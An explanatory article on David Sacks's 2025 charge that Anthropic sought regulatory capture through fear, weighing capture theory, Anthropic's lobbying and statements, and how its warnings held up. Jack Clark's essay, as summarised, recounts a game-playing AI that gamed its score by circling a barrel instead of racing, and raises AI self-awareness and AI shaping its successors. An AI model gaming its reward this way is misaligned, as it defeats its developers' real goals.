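# Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture through fear

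## Anthropic, and what a charge of regulatory capture claims

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Former employees of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements at OpenAI over AI safety. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, who became Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who became its president. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026.

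Anthropic describes advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, and it sells some of the most advanced AI there is. Its explanation is roughly that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, so it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest capability of the time, than developers who worry less. A company at the frontier, on this view, can study dangers in the systems where they first appear, and competitors and legislators have a reason to listen to it. The argument is weakest on Anthropic's effect on other developers. If one more strong competitor makes them hurry, the argument can fail even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely believes it. Anthropic finished training a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, citing a need for more safety testing and a wish not to start a race. OpenAI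 released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Under the share structure at the time of the stock market listing, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect the other three. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. This structure protects management from investors who want it to focus less on safety and more on earnings. But management is equally free to pursue profit, so outsiders can't tell from the structure which of the two it prefers.

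In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules for itself that tied safeguards to what its models could do. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time in level 2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had some low-level ability to act autonomously, would reach level 3 and need tighter security and stricter conditions for release. Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards were not ready, but it weakened that promise in a 2026 rewrite.

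The policy bound only Anthropic, and no outside body enforced it. The company has since supported some laws that would place similar duties on all large developers, and the accusation concerns that support. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

### Two meanings of capture

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. The term covers two rather different stories.

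In one form of regulatory capture, an industry obtains the rules it wants. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, something an industry acquires, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can prohibit and compel, which no private firm can do. Stigler wrote that an industry might use that power to obtain subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, act against substitute products, and fix prices. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than cash. Import quotas for American oil refiners cost consumers some $5 billion a year, and $2.5 billion in cash would have been as attractive to the industry, except that every newcomer to refining would have claimed a share of it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never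 uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the idea now goes by his name.

In the other version, legislators set up an agency to restrain an industry, and over the years the industry bends it to its own purposes. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* traces this older version to the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein in the 1950s. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research allows for both versions. His broad definition covers special interests affecting any kind of state intervention, and his narrow one covers regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies meant to control them.

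The charge against Anthropic mostly concerns laws that legislators were still writing, so it follows Stigler's account, with fear added as the means of persuasion. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies since the printing press have brought wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation tends to entrench the big firms, which are the best organised to shape it. He would leave AI mostly to the general law of fraud, contract and injury. The pattern he describes can occur without anyone spreading fear on purpose, but Anthropic's accusers say the company did so deliberately.

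### What proof would take

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Under Carpenter's test, the accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, and show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry. The accuser must also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. According to Wallach, Carpenter and Moss complain that claims of capture usually don't establish causation.

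A match between a rule and a company's wishes is therefore weak evidence of capture, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, citing Carpenter. The company may have wanted something that legislators were going to do anyway. Visible lobbying can also achieve less than it seems to. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The analysis covers written comments to agencies, so we can infer little from it about a private meeting with a senator.

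Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with a different rule or none, and weak when the industry has made a rule worse but the rule still does more good than harm. In the conclusion to the same book, they find no compelling evidence for the older view that powerful incumbents inevitably capture their regulators.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most useful study of regulatory capture in AI. It defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and that industry influence produced. Under this definition, successful lobbying for a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law passed without industry influence. In early 2024, the researchers interviewed 17 policy experts, most of them in the United States and none then working for a developer of general-purpose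 AI. A majority feared that capture would bring weak rules or no rules. Only three raised the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those three doubted it. One said that AI companies had not yet built enough of a business to want protection for it. The other thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered in a market where a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The interviews are old for this field, and the remark about having no business to protect is out of date now that Anthropic's yearly revenue runs to tens of billions of dollars. More relevant today is a former congressional staffer's suggestion, in the same interviews, that a large company may want the law to copy what it already does, so that it spends nothing more while its competitors have to catch up. Some experts also saw Anthropic's RSP as a way to set the agenda for regulation before legislators had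 one, although Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful.

News coverage also links capture with arguments for weaker rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they class as mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it. The researchers count Anthropic among the companies of "Big AI". They do not claim to measure how much capture takes place, which cannot be determined from a sample of news articles.

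Those who allege capture can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, citing, among others, statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. A 2015 essay in Democracy Journal raises the related worry that talk of capture can be little more than an accusation of bad faith and can distract from whether a policy is any good. The essay then asks whether that risk is really so high.

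### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that also binds it if the rule burdens its competitors more, letting the company earn more from extra sales or higher prices than the rule costs it. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this mechanism in 1983 and called it "raising rivals' costs".

In this invented example, a law requires every AI developer to run a compliance programme with staff, audits and legal advice, which costs $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. The last column shows the result if the law instead covers only developers with annual revenue above $450 million.

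| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, all firms covered | Same, with a $450 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 200% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without a threshold, the smallest firm will go out of business unless its investors cover the cost, while the largest will barely be affected. The cost is fixed, so it does not rise with each extra customer. It mainly keeps firms out of the market or pushes them out, and does much less to raise the prices of those that remain.

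The threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance but creates a problem for mid-sized firms that their largest competitors don't face. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit before compliance costs. With $450 million in revenue, just under the threshold, it earns $90 million a year. With $500 million, it earns $100 million but pays $10 million for compliance, so the extra $50 million in sales adds no profit.

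A startup that plans to cross the threshold also loses some value. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent cost of $10 million a year is equivalent to a single cost of $100 million on the day it begins. If that day is five years away, the equivalent cost today is about $62 million for a startup that is certain to cross the threshold, and about $6 million for one with a one-in-ten chance. Investors would take this into account, but it would seldom decide whether they invest.

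Legislators often treat small firms more leniently, as Stigler noticed. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed the difference to small firms' political strength, which is greater than their share of the market.

A threshold set in training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) will cover a young company that trains a very large model with investors' money, even if it has almost no revenue. If that company has $5 million in revenue and spends $1 billion on a training run, ten million dollars is 200% of its revenue but 1% of the training run, and the second figure is probably the better guide to whether it can afford the expense. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that because the frontier moves so fast,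 a fixed compute threshold that covers only the leaders today will come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

Regulation can also affect rivals unequally for reasons other than size. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. As Ball notes, these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models. A duty to monitor use would cost a company like Anthropic, which runs Claude on computers under its control, a moderate sum, but some open-weight developers could not comply however much they spent. A firm that already runs the required compliance programme voluntarily also pays nothing extra when the law demands it. Accusers can read this last point as Anthropic wanting to impose its own habits on everyone else, while defenders can reply that it has been paying for precautions its competitors skip, and that the law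 would end their cost advantage.

### Four claims inside the charge

"Regulatory capture through fear" contains four separate claims:

- The danger is exaggerated.
- The rule favours Anthropic over its rivals.
- Anthropic brought the rule about.
- Advantage was the aim.

Testing for exaggeration requires comparing what Anthropic said with what people knew at the time and what happened later. If Anthropic believed a warning that turned out to be wrong, the resulting law may be bad, but on Carpenter and Moss's definition it would be a mistake rather than capture.

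Whether a rule favours Anthropic depends on whom it covers, what it requires of them, and which of them already do it. The answer can also differ from one rival to another. A requirement that costs OpenAI and Google as much as it costs Anthropic gives Anthropic no advantage over them, but it may still burden a smaller company or a developer of open-weight models.

Anthropic's endorsement of a bill is weak evidence that the company helped it become law if the bill had an author, a majority and a governor willing to sign it before the endorsement. Amendments that the company requested and received are better evidence, and so are votes that changed after its lobbyists called, though outsiders rarely learn of those.

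The aim is the hardest part to establish, because companies do not publish their worst motives, and the people within a company may not share the same ones. Without internal documents, the best evidence is what a company does when safety conflicts with its own advantage, especially when its choice requires a large sacrifice.

The charge could fail even if three of these claims were true. A company might overstate a danger, lobby for a law and profit from it while believing that the law would save lives. Conversely, a company might want an advantage and get a law that does not give it one.

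### Gaining from a justified rule

A rule that benefits particular firms can still be worth having. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples of laws that serve a public purpose but favor large firms. Drug companies in the United States must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the business.

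AI seems especially prone to this overlap. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) observe that the most capable models cost a great deal to train but very little to run for one more user, which pushes the market toward a few producers. They see this as a reason to regulate quality and safety, since competition will not ensure either. They also expect that concentration may contribute to regulatory capture. Concentration therefore strengthens both the case for rules and the firms best placed to shape them in their own favor. Expertise has a similar double effect. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* uses a formal model to show that the prospect of winning over a regulator can lead an industry to produce more information, which can improve the rules.

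Stigler's own statistics include a case where the law reflected both an industry's interest and the public's. In the early 1930s all 48 American states limited the weight of trucks. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight, but heavy trucks also damaged bad roads. Stigler found that the limits for four-wheel trucks were stricter where railroads had more to fear from trucks, and also where fewer roads had a good surface. The railroads' gain from the limits therefore didn't show whether the public lost. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station and only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the railroad between them. A truck does the same damage to a road whether or not there is a second station on its route, so only the railroads' interest explains the lower limit.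 A clause in an AI bill that only a large developer's interest could explain would be much stronger evidence of capture than the developer's support for the bill.

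## The October 2025 charge by David Sacks and Anthropic's reply

Sacks had been criticising Anthropic for months before his October post made the quarrel widely known. He is a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive who became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. In May 2025 he said on *All-In*, the technology and politics podcast he co-hosts, that Amodei habitually took a legitimate concern about AI and announced the most sensational version of it to get headlines. Freedom Bunker, a partisan website that quotes the episode, reports that his examples included Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons. He also mentioned the prediction that half of white-collar jobs would disappear.

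Sacks said it was reasonable to worry about widespread job loss, or about a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) that grew beyond human control, but that there was no evidence for the level of alarm. He then asked why anyone would inflate these worries, and answered that there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about". At this stage he was accusing Anthropic of exaggeration and hinting at an ulterior motive, but in the quoted remarks he mentions no law or competitor.

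### Clark's essay

The October post was a reply to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay first given as a talk at an AI conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but humanity, Clark writes, finds "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He adds that some people are spending a great deal of money to persuade the public otherwise.

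Apart from its imagery, Clark's argument is fairly conventional for the field. For more than a decade, AI systems have gained surprising abilities as developers trained them with more computing power, and Clark sees no technical obstacle that would stop this. Developers set up the conditions for a system to grow, then test it to learn what it can do, rather than designing each ability. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, found more signs of situational awareness: the model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark says his argument doesn't depend on whether such a system is conscious. The behaviour frightens him because nobody can fully explain or predict what produces it.

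Clark also worries about the goals AI systems pursue. In 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its training rewarded a high score, so instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles to hit the same high-scoring barrel, bouncing off walls and catching fire each time. Clark sees the same problem in language models trained toward a rough stand-in for helpfulness. AI tools had also begun to write parts of the software behind later AI systems, and he could imagine a future system with its own preferences about how its successor should turn out.

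Clark's confidence changes a good deal within a few lines. He writes that he is sure the pile of clothes is coming to life, and that an increasingly self-aware system will surely think for itself one day about its own design. He then says only that he can't rule this out. Both those looking for fear-mongering and those defending Clark can therefore find a line to quote.

Clark's requests are modest by comparison. He wants AI companies to talk to far more people outside the field and listen to labour groups and religious leaders. He wants the public to force companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about systems whose goals have gone wrong. He does not propose licensing AI development or limiting who may do it, and he does not mention SB 53, the transparency law for large AI developers that California's governor had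 signed about two weeks earlier. However, one passage fits Sacks's reading. Clark writes that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", that some crisis will surely come, and that policy ideas should be ready when it does.

### The post of 14 October

Clark published the essay on 13 October, and Sacks answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and wrote that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported the post for Bloomberg within hours, in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

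Those two sentences contain all four claims of the charge: exaggeration, harm to smaller rivals, cause and intent. Sacks gave no evidence for them in the post. Clark's essay could support the claim of exaggeration, but it does not discuss any particular bill.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was the main cause of state AI bills is the easiest part of his charge to check, and it looks too strong. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, an article hostile to Sacks, found little evidence that Anthropic was single-handedly behind the states' AI laws. California had already tried to regulate AI safety in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had convened academics and industry experts to advise on the subject before Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Anthropic's support may still have helped. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory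 capture"*, it was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly. It had also nearly tripled its lobbying spending, to $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, a figure that Gizmodo takes from Politico. But OpenAI had spent more on lobbying in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025, and supporting one Californian law doesn't make Anthropic the main cause of bills across the country.

Clark replied on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard. He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing", since Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and differed slightly in some. According to The Decoder, he said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress, and he compared the law to the labels on food and medicine. He also hoped that simple rules would help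 AI avoid the restrictive, reactive regulation that he thinks the nuclear industry suffered. That argument is as much about commerce as about safety, because a company that expects to sell AI for decades has good reason to fear a backlash. Such a company can want mild rules early on without wanting to hurt any rival.

On 15 October, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described the post as an escalation of frustration that had been building for months. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He said the hostility came from Anthropic, writing that its strategy was "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, 2025, *Anthropic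 tries to defuse White House backlash*).

This new accusation does not fit easily with the first. A company that wants federal officials to write rules in its favour would normally try to stay on good terms with them. Antagonising the White House makes more sense if the company hopes to get its rules from the states, where Sacks said the damage was coming from, or if it simply disagrees with the White House.

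### Who joined in, and what they owned

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared one of Sacks's posts and broadened the criticism. He argued that the AI safety lobby and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much AI safety work, had long been allied with the left and were angry at losing influence. Nolan quotes him accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. This was the most specific charge made that month, and it has some force, because a state law that covers the country's leading AI developers can become a national rule in practice without a vote in Congress.

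On 20 October Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Hoffman is a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that by his own account has invested in Anthropic. He grouped the company with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which he said were trying to deploy AI thoughtfully and safely, and said that some other labs clearly disregarded safety. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* took that last remark as a jab at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

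Hoffman vouched for Anthropic's character. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk added, "Indeed." Nobody in this exchange discussed whether Anthropic had shaped a law in its own favour.

In a third version of the charge, Sacks wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. The law Anthropic had supported, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. It is not obvious how either provision would change the political slant of a chatbot's answers.

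Several of the accusers stood to gain from lighter regulation or from a weaker Anthropic. Sacks is a general partner of Craft Ventures, a fund he co-founded that invests in startups. According to Gizmodo, he and the fund said they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency investments. But in July 2025, while Sacks was advising the president, Craft put $22 million into Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. The press release described Craft as "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks".

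Sacks was a special government employee, a status that limited him to 130 days of work a year and exempted him from Senate confirmation and some financial disclosure. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to ask whether he had exceeded the limit. Musk competes directly with Anthropic. Other Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* describes this one as pro-AI.

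Anthropic also had a lot at stake. By Amodei's figures, its recent revenue, scaled up to a year, had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. It held federal contracts and had hired a lobbying firm, Continental Strategy, to press its case in Washington. Given Sacks's fund and Anthropic's revenue, there is reason to check both his claim that regulation was damaging startups and the company's assurance that it wasn't.

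### Amodei's statement of 21 October

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) responds to what he calls a recent increase in inaccurate claims about the company's policies. He does not name Sacks, mention Clark's essay or use the words "regulatory capture".

He begins with Anthropic's work with the federal government. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Claude was already in use on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a defence software company. Anthropic was also offering Claude to the whole federal government for $1, under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

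All this is decent evidence that Anthropic was not an enemy of the administration, at least as a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* lists Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic in the Pentagon award, and GSA (2025) announced the $1 offer as "another" of its deals, so this is not a sign of special favour. The contracts have little bearing on the charge of regulatory capture. If anything, they would give Anthropic more contact with officials, and a critic would want to know how the company used it.

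Amodei also notes that Anthropic praised Trump's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy, and supported the administration's efforts to expand energy supply. He adds that he talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, that the company had hired both Republicans and Democrats, and that former senior Trump officials sat on its advisory council. These points, too, address only the charge of partisan hostility.

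Amodei says that Anthropic "respectfully disagreed with a single proposed amendment" to a much larger bill in Congress. The amendment was a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Amodei objected that it blocked the states without offering any federal rules in their place, and he notes that the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That vote makes it hard to call Anthropic's position left-wing. But "a single proposed amendment" makes the disagreement sound smaller than it was, because the moratorium would have stopped nearly all state action on AI, and that was the main issue on which Sacks and Anthropic differed.

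Amodei says that Anthropic has long preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI is moving too fast to wait for Congress. The company had already stated this preference in its endorsement of SB 53, five weeks before Sacks's post. However, Amodei does not really answer Krishnan's complaint. He notes that most of America's leading AI labs have their headquarters in California, which explains why a California law would be useful and why Krishnan objected to one.

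The most important part of the statement concerns SB 53's exemption for smaller firms, which frees companies with gross annual revenue below $500 million from the duty to publish safety protocols. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported the exemption to protect startups and proposed an early version of it. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* wrongly calls the limit a profit threshold. It is based on revenue, so a company with large sales must publish protocols even if it is losing money.

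If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic tried to shape the bill and may have succeeded. But the exemption it asked for helps small competitors, and a company that wanted to raise their costs would have asked for the opposite. Anthropic was far above the $500 million limit, with a run rate already at $1 billion at the start of 2025. The exemption is a strong answer to the complaint about startups under SB 53. It is a weaker answer for a startup that expects to grow past the limit, and it doesn't address the effect of laws in other states, which Sacks had also blamed on Anthropic.

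Amodei next argues that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of them and works with hundreds of accelerators and venture capital firms, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". This is convincing for startups that build products on Claude, because Anthropic sells more when there are more of them. But Sacks's phrase "the startup ecosystem" also covers startups that train their own large models and hope to take those customers from Anthropic, and Amodei's argument doesn't apply to them. If a rule hurt only those developers, Anthropic would lose few sales and might gain some.

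He then addresses the argument that state laws could cause the US to lose the AI race to China. He says that selling American chips to Chinese data centres is the greater danger, and adds that Anthropic has given up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. Anthropic and the administration openly disagreed about chip sales, so this argument does little to rebut the charge that the company is the administration's foe.

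Amodei addresses political bias last. He cites a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Claude 3.5 Sonnet less biased than the models of most other major providers. He also cites a May Stanford study of how biased users thought various models were, in which he says people rated many other companies' models as more biased than Anthropic's. Both studies predate the models on sale in October, and for those he relies on Anthropic's own tests. He concedes that no model is politically balanced in every reply. The outside evidence is enough to reject the idea that Anthropic's models were uniquely biased, although that question has nothing to do with who gains from a law.

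Amodei does not answer the accusation of fear-mongering. He says that Anthropic speaks honestly about risks and benefits, but he does not mention biological weapons, mass unemployment or loss of control, the subjects Sacks had accused him of sensationalizing. A statement meant to reassure the White House may not be the place to repeat them. He also does not defend Clark's essay or address the claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the states' activity. On motive, he points to the company's status as a public benefit corporation and its mission to make AI benefit everyone.

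### What commentators made of it

Axios wrote that Anthropic had stuck to its positions but that the public dispute was forcing it into damage control. 404 Media was harsher about the tone, writing that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump".

The most useful defence of Anthropic's sincerity came from a journalist with no stake in the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that after many years of judging corporate claims, he believed Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought they and Sacks really disagreed about the technology, which was making large advances but still failing at simple tasks. He suggested that Sacks saw steady progress in a competitive market and thought the predictions of catastrophe had already been disproved, while Clark thought it was too early to say because AI might learn to improve itself and then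 advance much faster. Albergotti's judgment is an informed personal impression. If he is right, Clark and Amodei were not acting in bad faith, though the laws could still favour Anthropic.

Sacks thought Anthropic was overstating the danger, but Albergotti also reported criticism from two people on the safety side, who thought the company wasn't acting as though it believed its own warnings. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk, agreed that Anthropic's employees were truly worried, and thought this made the company's mission hypocritical. In his view, a company that warns of the danger and builds the technology anyway makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos and was debating Shapira, wanted Anthropic to change its message to government and say that it was well placed to handle the safety problem, but that it would be better if no company were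 moving toward superintelligence.

404 Media, which is critical of both sides, wrote that many of the AI industry's fiercest critics would call Clark's essay self-serving, because talk of a mysterious and powerful creature makes AI companies seem more valuable. It added that some of them would also agree with Sacks that the companies use this impression to shape regulation in favour of incumbents. But a frightening description of a product may attract investors and customers even if legislators ignore it, so evidence that Anthropic profits from alarm would not by itself be evidence of regulatory capture. 404 Media objected to the people making the charge, arguing that Sacks and Musk had found a better way to influence regulation for their own companies and investments, by working for the president directly and bullying competitors in public.

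In *The Devil You Know*, an essay otherwise rather sympathetic to Sacks and his allies, Leicht argues that they targeted the AI safety movement because doing so carried little political risk. No Republican senator belonged to it. Republicans who worried about jobs or child safety were often more hostile to technology than AI safety advocates were, but Sacks could not attack them without starting a fight inside his own party. Leicht also thinks the movement partly brought the attacks on itself through overreach and hasty political alliances. He wanted Sacks's camp and the safety movement to strike a deal on federal rules, since populists who replaced Sacks might produce AI policy that both sides would consider worse.

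### From November 2025 to Sacks's departure

No deal followed that autumn. In November Sacks turned his criticism to the funders of AI safety work, especially Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He claimed that its money had paid for more than warnings about risks. According to Fortune (2025), Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised, and that it also expected AI to speed up science and economic growth.

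Amodei went to Washington on 4 December to repair relations. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reports that he met Trump administration officials and a group of senators from both parties to discuss AI policy and export controls. An Anthropic spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive" and stressed that the company shared Trump's goal of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race. But Amodei was still arguing for strict controls on chip exports. That same week, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was in Washington arguing against them to Trump and Republican lawmakers.

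Sacks stepped down as special adviser on 26 March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. On *All-In* the next day, he repeated that Anthropic had a regulatory capture strategy and described its aim as a system in which companies would need Washington's permission to release new models or sell advanced chips abroad. But according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, he conceded that the company's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. This is a large concession because it casts doubt on the claim that Anthropic was seeking an advantage.

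By June, Krishnan was also preparing to leave, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence over AI policy passing to a broader group of officials. Despite the concession about motive, Sacks was again calling Amodei's strategy regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

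## Anthropic's warnings and what happened afterwards

Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons, office jobs, a Chinese spying campaign and the hacking ability of its own model are specific enough to test Sacks's complaint about sensationalism. The warnings about hacking have held up best, although outsiders still can't verify the most striking figure in the account of the spying campaign. The biology warning looks premature on the evidence from 2025, and the period covered by the jobs forecast doesn't end until 2030.

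A law based on an accurate warning can still be a bad one if it does little about the danger or mainly burdens smaller developers.

### Biological weapons

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee that was considering how to regulate AI. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) described six months of research by Anthropic and biosecurity experts into whether language models could help someone do harm with biology. He said that some of the necessary steps take expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook, and that the models of 2023 could supply part of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". He warned of a serious danger that AI could supply the rest within "2-3 years" unless developers put suitable safeguards in place. Far more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

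Amodei called his forecast a straightforward extrapolation. By his figures, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one or two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those rates come to roughly 6 to 20 times a year. But nobody can tell from growth in computing how good a model must be before it can guide somebody through laboratory work. Anthropic's own findings would have helped with that, but Amodei gave only a coarse summary of them in public and offered senators a private briefing. He had a good reason not to publish the details, but without them the public could not check the forecast.

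The two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of the idea, which was run near the start of that period. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

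The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached almost every intermediate step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

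The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62 times. A modest benefit is quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

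At the two-year mark, AI had not filled in all the missing pieces for beginners, so the warning was premature for them. The question remains open for the stronger models of 2026 and for people with some training in biology, who can more easily notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body Anthropic co-founded, was one of the trial's funders and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

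Amodei's condition about safeguards also makes the warning hard to refute from events alone, because Anthropic can credit the safeguards if no attack happens. The trial avoids much of this problem because the researchers used models with the classifiers turned off. Anthropic's later reports of misuse are less informative. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists biological misuse among the activities that Anthropic says it disrupted. According to WDBO, an American radio station, one case involved a request for help in making a virus more harmful. That is evidence that somebody wanted such help, but not that Claude could have provided it.

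In 2023, Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests during the development of all new models and to keep models off the market if they failed. He accepted that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development". He also wanted strict cybersecurity standards for Anthropic and other frontier developers, and money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to improve the science of testing.

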